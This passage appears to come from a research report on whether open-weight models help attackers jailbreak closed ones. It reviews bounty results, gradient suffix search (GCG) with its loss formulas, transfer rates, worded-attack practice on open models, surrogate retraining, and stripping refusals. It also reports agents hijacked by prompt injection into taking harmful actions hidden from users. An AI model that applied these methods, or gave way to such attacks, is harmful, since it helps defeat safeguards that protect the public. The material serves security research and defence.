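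A jailbreak can also make the model less capable, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scatter a request across a longer text and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other.

### Jailbreaks within a day of release

News reports often make jailbreaking look much easier than these figures do. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, according to a spokesperson. Within a day, at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. The security company NeuralTrust obtained instructions for a petrol bomb in three messages, and Tenable, another security company, did so in four. A third, SPLX,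 ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave the model a security score of 2.4% with no safety-related system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text) and 43.4% with a basic one.

These results show that a short conversation could still get past GPT-5's refusal training on some requests, despite thousands of hours of testing. They show little about the requests OpenAI defended most heavily. Instructions for petrol bombs are easy to find elsewhere, and getting one answer about them isn't a universal jailbreak. OpenAI set a much harder test for biology and chemistry, offering $25,000 for one prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions without triggering its moderation. UK AISI's timings show that the same model can take 10 minutes to jailbreak for ordinary harms and 5 hours for biology, so the headlines and the companies' claims can both be accurate.

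A similar dispute followed the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. HEAL Security reported Anthropic's claim that over 1,000 hours of bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak. It also reported that a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had then defeated the model's classifiers. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined examples shared by a researcher and rejected the claim of a dangerous breach. The company found that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

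Amazon found another way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to review code for security flaws. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed a letter arguing that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.7, could do similar reviews (Fortune, 2026). If they are right, the jailbreak added little to what people could already do with other models.

### What the bounties pay

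Rewards for universal jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for the prototype, up to $25,000 for a later version that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and up to $35,000 in later campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a prompt that gets the model to answer five biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

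A reward is only loose evidence of what a jailbreak costs. If nobody claims it, the people allowed to try probably expected to spend more than they would earn, or had better-paid work. At 580 hours per success, Anthropic's top reward comes to about $60 an hour, which is unlikely to attract many leading specialists. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants with stronger incentives might find more powerful attacks. OpenAI's programme is private and its participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has won.

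Actual payments have been modest. Anthropic paid $95,000 during the prototype's bounty and $55,000 to the four people who completed the public demo. It got thousands of hours of work for that money, partly because most participants earned little or nothing, whereas a criminal who hired jailbreakers by the hour would also have to pay for failed attempts.

### How much an open model could save

When safeguards are weak, an open model can improve little on hand-written jailbreaks. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour (an assumed rate), a 10-minute jailbreak costs about $33 and a 7-hour one about $1,400. An attacker who has such an expert can't save more than those amounts by using an open model.

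Attackers could save more effort against the strongest safeguards, but an open model is a poor place to practise getting past them. Anthropic's classifiers account for most of the difficulty of jailbreaking its models. On a sample of prompts from the prototype's bounty, Sharma and colleagues measured a success rate of about 14% against the model's refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. A downloaded model doesn't come with those classifiers, so the attacker still has to test on the company's servers to learn what the classifiers block.

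Attackers without an expert have more to gain from an open model. Only four of the 339 people in Anthropic's demo got the model to answer all eight questions, even though the participants had volunteered for a jailbreaking contest. An open model would help a beginner most if it could write the jailbreaks itself. A closed model could also write them if it didn't refuse, as some of the bounty's participants may have found when they used other language models for help.

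## Gradient search on an open model, replayed on a closed one

A beginner who can't write jailbreaks could use a program to find one. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a gradient search by Zou and colleagues, does this on a downloaded model.

### How the search works

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate how likely it is to give a particular reply. For GCG, the attacker first chooses a target reply, usually a short opening in which the model agrees to help, because a model that starts by agreeing often goes on to help. The program then searches for a suffix that makes this opening likely.

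Let *x* be the harmful request, *s* the suffix and *y* the target reply. The program tries to minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y \mid x \oplus s)$$

where *x* ⊕ *s* is the request followed by the suffix. The loss falls as the target reply becomes more likely. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6 and a probability of 50% gives 0.7.

The program can't try every suffix. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens. So it starts from an arbitrary suffix and changes one token at a time, using the gradient to find promising swaps. Inside the model, a list of numbers called an embedding represents each token. If *e*ᵢ is the embedding of the current token at position *i* and *e*ᵥ that of a possible replacement, the swap changes the loss by roughly

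$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}(e_v - e_i)$$

as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *TAO-Attack*. A single gradient calculation is enough to rank all possible swaps. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The program therefore runs the model on a few hundred highly ranked swaps, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss and starts another round.

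A search takes many rounds. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used 800 rounds of 256 candidate prompts, or 204,800 prompts per search. When the search runs on a downloaded model, none of these prompts reaches the servers of the closed model's company.

A low loss doesn't guarantee a successful jailbreak, because the model may agree at first and then refuse, or give a harmless answer. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) therefore keep a varied set of candidates from the whole search and check the open model's full reply to each. They send only the candidates that pass to the closed model.

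### One suffix for many requests and models

The search above produces a suffix for one request on one model. To get a universal suffix, the program adds up the losses over *N* requests and *M* surrogate models:

$$\min_{s} \; \sum_{j=1}^{M} \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_j(y_i \mid x_i \oplus s)$$

Here *p*ⱼ is the probability under model *j*, and each request *x*ᵢ has its own target reply *y*ᵢ. Because the suffix has to work for many requests and on several models, it can't rely on the wording of one request, or as much on the quirks of one model. The search takes more computing time because each round involves every request and every model. In experiments by Hofer and colleagues, a search took about 1.5 hours on one high-end graphics card for a single task and about 21.9 hours for a universal attack trained on 18 tasks.

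Models from different families are harder to combine in one search because each family splits text into tokens in its own way, and a gradient for one family's tokens doesn't directly apply to another's. Gradient searches therefore usually combine models that share a vocabulary, which limits the variety of surrogates.

### Why a suffix might transfer, and why it often doesn't

Gupta and colleagues attributed transfer to models trained on similar data learning similar mappings from input to output. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models by measuring each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. Adding this direction to a model's activity makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting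 it reduces refusals.

Ball and colleagues then generated 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four small open models. Suffixes that pushed a model's activity further from the refusal direction transferred better. Requests that activated the direction only weakly were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests barely predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other. If different models represent refusal in similar ways, a suffix that suppresses it in one may do the same in others.

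Suffixes also transferred better from a Llama 3.2 model to a less strongly safety-trained Qwen 2.5 model than in the other direction. The comparison covers only one pair of models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. If the pattern is general, it puts attackers at a disadvantage, because their surrogate is usually less well defended than their target.

Transfer can also fail because the search fits the suffix too closely to the surrogate. Nurlanov and colleagues found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the model used for the search, while suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to closed models. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar pattern when 15 suffixes were reused on other requests. Those with a high loss worked 71.3% of the time, and those with a low loss 46.3%. The sample is small and the test didn't cover transfer to another model, but the result also suggests that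 more optimization can make a suffix less general.

Even a suffix that suppresses refusal in both models may run into the company's classifiers, which the surrogate lacks.

### Gradient search against query-only search

Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP, the query-only method in which one language model writes and revises attacks on another. They tested both on AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a bank account on a user's behalf. Each attack was a prompt injection, an instruction that the attacker hides in text the agent will read, such as an email. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the hidden instruction. A program checked this by inspecting the result, for example whether the agent had sent a particular email.

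The test set paired each of five ordinary tasks with each of four malicious ones in each of four settings (office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging), for 80 pairs. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, universal TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and universal GCG 24.1%. Attacks built for a single task did about equally well, at 44.6% and 23.0%. TAP was also faster, at 0.6 hours per single-task search and 2.4 hours per universal one, though these times don't reflect the API fees for GPT-5, which wrote TAP's attacks.

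To test transfer, Hofer and colleagues took 20 task pairs on which GCG had succeeded against Qwen3-4B and sent the same attack text to seven other models. The table gives the success rates.

| Target | Text optimized for one task | Universal text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
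| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The universal text kept about half to three quarters of its success within the Qwen family, even though the largest Qwen model has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the surrogate. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it kept about a sixth. A shared model family therefore seems to matter more than similar size.

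Every attack method in the study had a low success rate on GPT-5, so poor transfer alone doesn't explain GCG's low rates there. On the full set of 80 pairs, even TAP, which could query GPT-5 and revise its attacks accordingly, succeeded only 4.5% to 4.7% of the time, while GCG text from open models succeeded less than 1% of the time. The fair comparison for GCG on GPT-5 is therefore with TAP, and the gap between them is smaller in percentage points than on Qwen3-4B but larger in proportion.

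TAP did better on GPT-5 without using open weights, so GCG would give an attacker no extra help there unless they needed to keep queries to a minimum. GCG might do better with more surrogates, since Hofer and colleagues optimized on only one model for the transfer test. They also do not settle whether the gap will persist as open models become as capable as closed ones.

### From prompt injections to jailbreaks

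A jailbreaker is the model's own user and has to get past its refusals, whereas someone who injects a prompt has to make an agent abandon or extend another person's task. The hidden instruction may be something the agent would readily do for its user, such as sending an email. GPT-5 often defeated injections by asking its user for more details, but this would do little to stop a jailbreaker, who could provide them.

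TAP's advantage over GCG doesn't carry over well to small open models. Xu and colleagues tested both methods on these models with ordinary harmful requests. GCG succeeded on 54% of the requests to Llama 2 and TAP on 4%, while their success rates on Vicuna and Mistral were within four percentage points of each other. Part of the difference may come from the attacker model, since few earlier tests of TAP used one as capable as GPT-5.

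The transfer result probably carries over better to jailbreaks. In both cases, GCG changes the probability of a chosen reply, and the text it produces fits the surrogate more closely than the target. But the study doesn't give a success rate for jailbreaks of GPT-5 or Claude, and most of the available direct tests of jailbreaks use older targets.

### Higher transfer rates on older models

Xu and colleagues improved GCG in two ways. Their loss also penalizes refusals and harmless answers that follow an agreeable opening, and their search prioritizes swaps that point in the direction of the gradient. They optimized one universal suffix on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and sent it to four closed models.

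In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small neural network on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had already found on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, then used it to generate new suffixes instead of searching for them. They tried 100 suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked.

Nurlanov and colleagues searched without gradients on several open models at once and sent up to 20 candidates per request.

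| Study | Tries per request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Other closed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1 | 82% | GPT-4 Turbo 8%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 6%, Gemini 2 Flash 4% |
| Nurlanov and colleagues | up to 20 | 82.9% | GPT-4 Turbo 22.0%, Gemini Pro 1.5 51.2% |
| Rajput and Subramanyam | 100 | 99% | GPT-4o 45% |

The rates above 80% all come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a ChatGPT model from 2022 and 2023. The newest target, Gemini 2 Flash, dates from around the start of 2025 and had the lowest rate. Nurlanov and colleagues say they didn't test input or output filters.

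GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have been weak against suffixes from almost any source. When Nurlanov and colleagues searched on one open model at a time, suffixes from Vicuna succeeded on 51.2% of the requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, while those from Llama 2 and Qwen succeeded on about 70%. These newer results cast doubt on Zou and colleagues' suspicion that GPT-3.5 broke easily because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs.

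The 45% on GPT-4o is the highest rate on an OpenAI model after GPT-3.5, but it depends on the 100 tries. If all requests were equally vulnerable and the tries were independent, a single suffix would work about 0.6% of the time (1 − 0.994^100 ≈ 45%), and an attacker would need around 170 attempts per success. Assuming independence is rough but not unreasonable. On Llama 2 13B, one suffix from the generator worked 5% of the time. With independent tries, that would give a 54% success rate for 15 tries, and Rajput and Subramanyam measured 48%.

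The generator does save time, producing suffixes for a request in about 0.04 seconds, compared with about six minutes for a GCG search. The suffixes it learned from were already public, so later attackers can benefit from someone else's search on open weights without running a large open model themselves. Their main remaining difficulties are querying the closed model and the risk that the company notices the queries.

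Nurlanov and colleagues' results depend on the choice of surrogates. With Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together, the attack succeeded on 51.2% of the requests to Gemini Pro 1.5, up from 31.7% with the best single surrogate. The same combination reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo, slightly less than Llama 2 alone. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 raised that to the 22.0% in the table but lowered the rates on the other two targets. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which combination works best on a given target. All these percentages are multiples of 1/41, so the test probably used 41 requests, and the rise from 12.2% to 22.0% would be four requests.

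Xu and colleagues included the 25 requests used to optimize the suffix in their test set, which probably raises their success rates somewhat. But their method still reached no more than 8% on the three closed models after GPT-3.5, while it jailbroke three open models on every request. An earlier improvement of GCG that they tested as a baseline also scored 100% on the open models and never exceeded 4% on those three closed ones. Gradient search has clearly improved more at breaking open models than at producing suffixes that transfer to closed ones.

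### Random swaps work about as well

The gradient contributes little to the search. Hofer and colleagues ran a version of GCG that proposed token swaps at random and kept the rest of the procedure unchanged. On Qwen3-4B, in two of the four settings, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the standard one about 25%. Nurlanov and colleagues found the same for jailbreaks. With equal computing budgets on Llama 2, plain random search succeeded on 42% of the requests and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error.

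The likely reason is that GCG's gradient only approximates the effect of a token swap, since it describes the loss close to the current token and a swap is a large jump. Both versions then measure the actual loss of every candidate and keep the best, and that step probably accounts for most of the attack's success. When Nurlanov and colleagues added a stricter loss and a better way to choose candidates, their success rate on Llama 2 rose to 78% with a single try per request, still without gradients.

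An attacker who searches without gradients still needs the probabilities of the target reply to measure the loss. The attacker can always get them from a downloaded model, but the provider of a closed model can withhold them. Random search failed in UK AISI's experiments, where it had no such feedback. Open weights therefore help this kind of attack by giving the attacker exact probabilities and unlimited private trials.

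Dropping the gradient also makes it easier to combine surrogates, because the program can propose a change as text, which each model splits into tokens in its own way. Nurlanov and colleagues credit this for much of their attack's transfer, although mixed results on GPT-4 Turbo make that less certain for better-defended targets.

### When the hosted model comes from a public one

Gradient search is much more likely to work when the closed model is built on a public one. Many companies take an open-weight model, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning) and sell access to the result. They keep the new weights private, but anyone can download the original model.

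In *One Leak Away* (2025), Tan, Wen and colleagues simulated this. They fine-tuned eight open chat models, with about 7 to 13 billion parameters, on five ordinary tasks each, such as mathematics and coding. They then developed attacks on the original models and tried them on the fine-tuned versions, which they had not queried before.

Plain GCG run on the original model succeeded against its fine-tuned versions on average between 9.4% and 39.6% of the time, depending on the original model. With full access to the fine-tuned versions, GCG succeeded between 29.6% and 70.2% of the time. Attacks built on the original were therefore about a third to a little over half as successful as those built with full access.

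Ancestry made a large difference in one of Tan and colleagues' baselines. They developed suffixes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Vicuna together, then tried them on all the fine-tuned models. The suffixes succeeded 40.2% of the time on descendants of that Llama 2 model, but between 0.6% and 21.8% of the time on descendants of the other seven.

A specialized attack did far better. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of the public model and recorded which jailbreaks still worked on them. The original model's internal activity predicted this with roughly 75% accuracy, so they used it to guide the search. The resulting attacks succeeded between 62.6% and 89.0% of the time. White-box access helps here because the attack uses the model's internal activity, which output probabilities alone would not reveal.

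The targets were still much easier to jailbreak than a major company's product. They were small, they had no classifiers in the main tests, and fine-tuning on ordinary tasks may have weakened their refusals. Tan and colleagues took models fine-tuned on one of these tasks and trained them further on human preferences. This only partly reduced the attack's success rates, to between 54% and 76%. But the specialized attack also worked fairly often on descendants of unrelated models, which suggests that weak targets explain some of the high success rates.

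*Snare* (2026) found almost no transfer, in either direction, between public models and adapted versions of them. Those adapted versions appear to include the paper's own defence against suffix search, so the result mainly suggests that a company can prevent transfer if it tries. Tan and colleagues also propose a defence, in which the company secretly rearranges and rescales the public model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its outputs. On four model families this cut the attack's success to between 18.2% and 31.2%. The size of the drop is surprising, because the rearranged model would respond to any attack text exactly as the original does until fine-tuning begins. The result would be worth replicating. A company can also keep secret which public model it used, because the attack assumes that the attacker knows this.

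A similar risk could arise when a company publishes a small model and keeps a larger relative closed. Hofer and colleagues' Qwen results suggest that a model with 4 billion parameters can be a useful surrogate for a much larger one from the same family. Google releases open Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models, and OpenAI has also published open-weight models. Neither Hofer and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues tested such a pair, so it's unclear whether each company's open and closed models are similar enough for attacks to carry over.

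## Practising worded attacks on an open model

An attacker can also practise jailbreaks written in ordinary language on a downloaded model, without using its gradients or token probabilities. This is much like jailbreaking a closed model by hand, except that the failed attempts stay on the attacker's own computer.

### How the practice works

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) automated this process using only open models. For each harmful request, a small model (Qwen3-8B) writes an invented conversation that makes the request look like a natural next step. The program sends the whole conversation to the practice target in one call. A judge model scores the reply from 0 (a full refusal) to 5 (a detailed guide that a novice could follow) and explains the score. Qwen3-8B then receives the earlier attempts, scores and explanations and writes a new conversation.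 The search stops when a reply scores 5 or after 100 attempts.

The graded score lets the program build on partial successes, which a closed model's classifier might block. The attacker can also sample many replies to the same text to check that it works reliably, and can then send the finished text unaltered to any other model.

Attacks on better-defended practice targets took more attempts. Qwen3-8B, which also served as a target, gave a complete or nearly complete answer (a score of 4 or 5) to all 50 test requests within 10 attempts each. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B did so for 40% of the requests within 10 attempts, 74% within 50 and 90% within 100. It gave no such answers to the unaltered requests.

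### Success on closed models

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published a test of this approach in September 2025. The lab used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train "investigator agents" that write jailbreaks in ordinary language. The test covered 48 high-risk tasks. In one run, Transluce optimized the attacks only against gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models. These attacks succeeded 89% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% on GPT-4.1 and 26% on Claude Sonnet 4. These rates measure how often the safeguards failed. An attacker would have got usable help less often, because some of the answers counted as successes contained wrong information.

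An attacker model trained against one target can also be useful against others. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes one that learned to write prompt injections against a leading model and then worked, without further training, on models it had not seen, including GPT-6-Luna. Because the model's skill at writing attacks carries over, it can write new ones when the old ones stop working.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 conversations that had received the top score on gpt-oss-120B and sent them unaltered to five closed models.

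| Closed target | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 | Replies scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 25 of 40 |

In both studies, the Claude models were much harder to jailbreak than the others. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic's safety training. But they tested the models through public APIs, so the scores don't distinguish a model's own refusals from blocks by any filter around it.

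Worded attacks developed on an open model don't seem to work much better on closed models from the same company. OpenAI made both gpt-oss models, yet attacks developed on them worked about as well on Google's models as on OpenAI's. The success rate was 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 88% and 89% respectively in Transluce's run. A shared maker could still help a little if OpenAI's closed models are otherwise harder to break than Google's, since that would hide the advantage.

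The rates in the table are probably somewhat too high. The judge was gpt-oss-120B, the same model the attacks were developed on, and no person checked its scores. The search also seems to have changed the requests. When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues sent gpt-oss-120B only the final message of each conversation, 48% of the replies scored 4 or 5, compared with none for the original requests. Rewording alone therefore achieved about half of the effect, and it may have made some requests milder. Only 10 of the 50 test requests concerned chemical or biological harm, where companies have concentrated their defences, so a 70% success rate on GPT-5 across mixed requests is weak evidence of how well its safeguards against biological weapons work.

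### Why a well-defended practice target works better

Before testing closed models, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tried the attacks from each open model on the other three. The table shows how often the replies scored 4 or 5.

| Developed on | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
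| gpt-oss-120B | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |

Attacks developed on the best-defended model, gpt-oss-120B, worked fairly well on every model, while attacks developed on the other models mostly failed against it. Model size doesn't explain this pattern, because Llama 3.1 70B is more than three times as large as gpt-oss-20B, yet attacks developed on Llama did worse against both gpt-oss models than attacks developed on those models did against Llama.

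A much larger data set shows the same asymmetry. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, usually, hide this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

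The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of tries on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's open Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded in 0% of tries on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in an earlier competition, attacks on robust models also worked well on weaker ones.

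The full results of the 2026 competition suggest a barrier between weak and robust models rather than between open and closed ones. Of the rerun attacks, 53% worked on the open Qwen model, 51% on Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. Hofer and colleagues cite the competition as evidence of a barrier between open and closed models because 95 attacks worked on Qwen but on no closed model. Those 95 are a selected set that the organisers released to the public, so they don't give a transfer rate.

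The competition covered prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, and the organisers asked companies to turn off their filters. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model for another, which probably raised the transfer rates. If so, it is harder to explain why attacks on Qwen never worked on Opus 4.5.

The asymmetry may arise because an attacker who practises on a weak model succeeds with crude attacks and has no reason to look for subtler ones. Hofer and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B often obeyed a text that claimed authority and ordered it to drop its current task. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary parts of the document it was reading, or presented the harmful action as a step towards what the user wanted.

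Good safety training therefore makes an open model more useful for practising attacks on closed models. It also makes the open model harder to misuse directly, at least until someone removes its refusals.

### What predicts transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict which jailbreaks will carry over from one model to another. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

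They used the scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ in two ways:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j \qquad\qquad \text{success} = \max_j \, s_j$$

If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.9, the jailbreak has a success of 0.9 but a strength of 0.09. Angell and colleagues measured strength on the source model, but they counted a jailbreak as working on the target if its success was at least 0.5, so one good answer in ten was enough.

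They also measured how similarly two models represent text. They fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model, recorded its internal activity at the end of each prompt, and listed the 100 other prompts with the most similar activity. If *G*_A and *G*_B are the sets of all such pairs of neighbours in models A and B, then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

A similarity of 0.28 means that the two models agree on about 44 of the 100 neighbours on average.

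The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it worked on the other. Strength was never a poor predictor for highly similar pairs, though it also predicted transfer well for some dissimilar pairs. The link between similarity and prediction was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. These results are consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding that attacks on internal representations mostly fail to transfer, because the similarity measure captures only whether two models encode the same prompts as alike. Two models can match in this way and still use quite different numbers to encode each prompt.

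Angell and colleagues then showed that an attacker can make a surrogate more similar to its target. They trained an open surrogate on an open target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and added 5,120 of the surrogate's own refusals so that it kept its safety training. In one of the three pairs of models they tried, this raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to 59. Known jailbreaks that were strong on the retrained surrogate worked better on the target, and so did new suffixes from a GCG search.

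Against a closed model, the attacker would need to send only harmless questions until the attack was ready. But all 20 models in the study were open, so the study doesn't show how well this works on a commercial product. A company that looks for customers copying its model might also notice tens of thousands of questions. Fewer might be enough, because similarity rose mostly early in training.

### Why wording carries over better than token strings

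Token strings from Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, while the conversations from gpt-oss-120B succeeded 70% of the time. Much of this gap may be due to differences other than wording. The conversations came from a surrogate about 30 times as large, they were jailbreaks instead of prompt injections, and the two studies used different criteria for success. Worded attacks from a weak surrogate can fail just as badly. Those from Qwen3-8B succeeded 2% of the time on gpt-oss-120B.

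Still, there are good reasons to expect worded attacks to carry over better than token strings. A search for wording gets only a rough score for each reply, so it can't fit an attack to one model's quirks as closely as a search for token strings can. Worded attacks also work through the meaning of the text, which models trained on similar data probably treat in similar ways.

The competition offers some support. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all using the same fictional setting, covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Hofer and colleagues found that worded attacks on Qwen3-4B were almost as successful on a kind of task that the search hadn't covered, while token strings lost more of their success. That test used the same model for both kinds of task, and on GPT-5 the worded attacks failed completely on the new kind.

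Worded attacks are also harder to filter out. A filter that flags improbable text can catch a string of meaningless tokens but will usually let a fluent conversation through.

### Could the attacker have queried the closed model instead?

The program in *ContextualJailbreak* used only the open model's replies during practice, so it could have run directly on GPT-5. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues mention another method, Jargon, whose developers report success rates of at least 90% on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash after optimizing the attack on each. The requests and judges may differ, so the comparison with 70% is rough. But it suggests that attackers who practise on an open model don't find attacks on these targets that they would miss by querying the targets directly.

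Practising on an open model doesn't save much money either. The search on gpt-oss-120B used at most 5,000 attempts, 100 for each of 50 requests. FAR.AI's random search cost roughly ten cents per prompt. At that rate, sending all 5,000 attempts to a closed model would cost about $500. An attacker who practises on the open model avoids that bill but has to buy or rent hardware that can run a model with 120 billion parameters.

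The reduction in exposure is larger. If GPT-5 were as hard to break as gpt-oss-120B, a direct search would need 10 to 50 attempts for a typical request, and OpenAI could record every failure. A conversation that has already worked on gpt-oss-120B succeeds on GPT-5 70% of the time, so the attacker needs about 1.4 attempts per success. How much this helps the attacker depends on how closely OpenAI watches for failed attempts.

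Practice helps less against the best-defended models. Even after the private search, 33 of the 40 conversations with Claude Opus 4.7 failed, so each success took nearly six attempts on average. The attacker would also have to get past any classifier on the company's servers.

Retraining a surrogate on the closed model's harmless answers requires open weights, and direct queries can't replace it. If it works on commercial models as it did between open ones, it could raise the success rate of attacks on a model that is hard to jailbreak, without adding harmful prompts to the logs of the company that runs it.

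## Open models as writers and judges of attacks

Attackers can also use open models to run an attack. Searches such as PAIR and TAP need one language model to write the jailbreak attempts and usually a second to score the target's replies. Both can be open even when the target is closed. Neither has to resemble the target, because the search sends its attempts to the target itself.

### Why attackers use open models for both jobs

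Hosted models often refuse to write jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) explains that most earlier studies therefore used open-weight or private uncensored models to write them. A model used as a judge can refuse too, as the grading model in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* sometimes did.

Removing an open model's refusals takes little training. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed them from 22 models by training each on about 1,500 harmful examples. Some open models have safeguards against such tampering, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple methods get past them.

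An open model also runs on the attacker's own hardware. With a hosted model, the provider would see the jailbreak attempts the model writes and the harmful answers it judges. Finally, the attacker can train an open model to write better jailbreaks.

### The judge matters less than the writer

Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge in their TAP searches for prompt injections and compared its verdicts with what the target did. The judge identified every successful attack but also rated many failed ones as successful. Of the attacks it rated successful, 52.3% worked on Qwen3-4B and only 29.4% on GPT-5. They think a more accurate judge could make the attack considerably more effective.

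Panfilov and colleagues found little benefit from a better judge. They ran PAIR with two small open models writing the attacks and changed only the judge. More capable judges agreed more closely with a neutral grader and were better at picking out the best attempt, but at least one of 25 attempts worked on about the same share of requests whichever judge was used.

Both results could be right. Hofer and colleagues' search stops once the judge's score passes a threshold, so a judge that is too generous can end it before any attack has worked. Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, counted every attempt. An attacker who reads the replies can make up for a poor judge, so a modest open model is probably good enough for judging.

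### Getting a closed model to write the attacks

When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write attacks without countermeasures, refusals spoiled nearly half of the searches. In 37% of searches, the refusal broke the required output format and left an empty attack. Another 10% ended with a refusal in the correct format. Sometimes GPT-5-mini wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it.

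Hofer and colleagues then reframed the task for the writer and told the judge to give the lowest scores when the target refused. Empty attacks fell to 2%, but refusals in the correct format rose to 21%, so about 23% of searches still failed in one of these two ways. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5-mini.

Kritz and colleagues first jailbroke the model that would write the attacks. An experienced red-teamer wrote a conversation that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help jailbreak other models. The same conversation then worked unchanged on 10 of 12 other models and versions, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It failed on an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept returning to refusals, and on the open model DeepSeek-R1, which treated the harmful request as meant for itself and refused.

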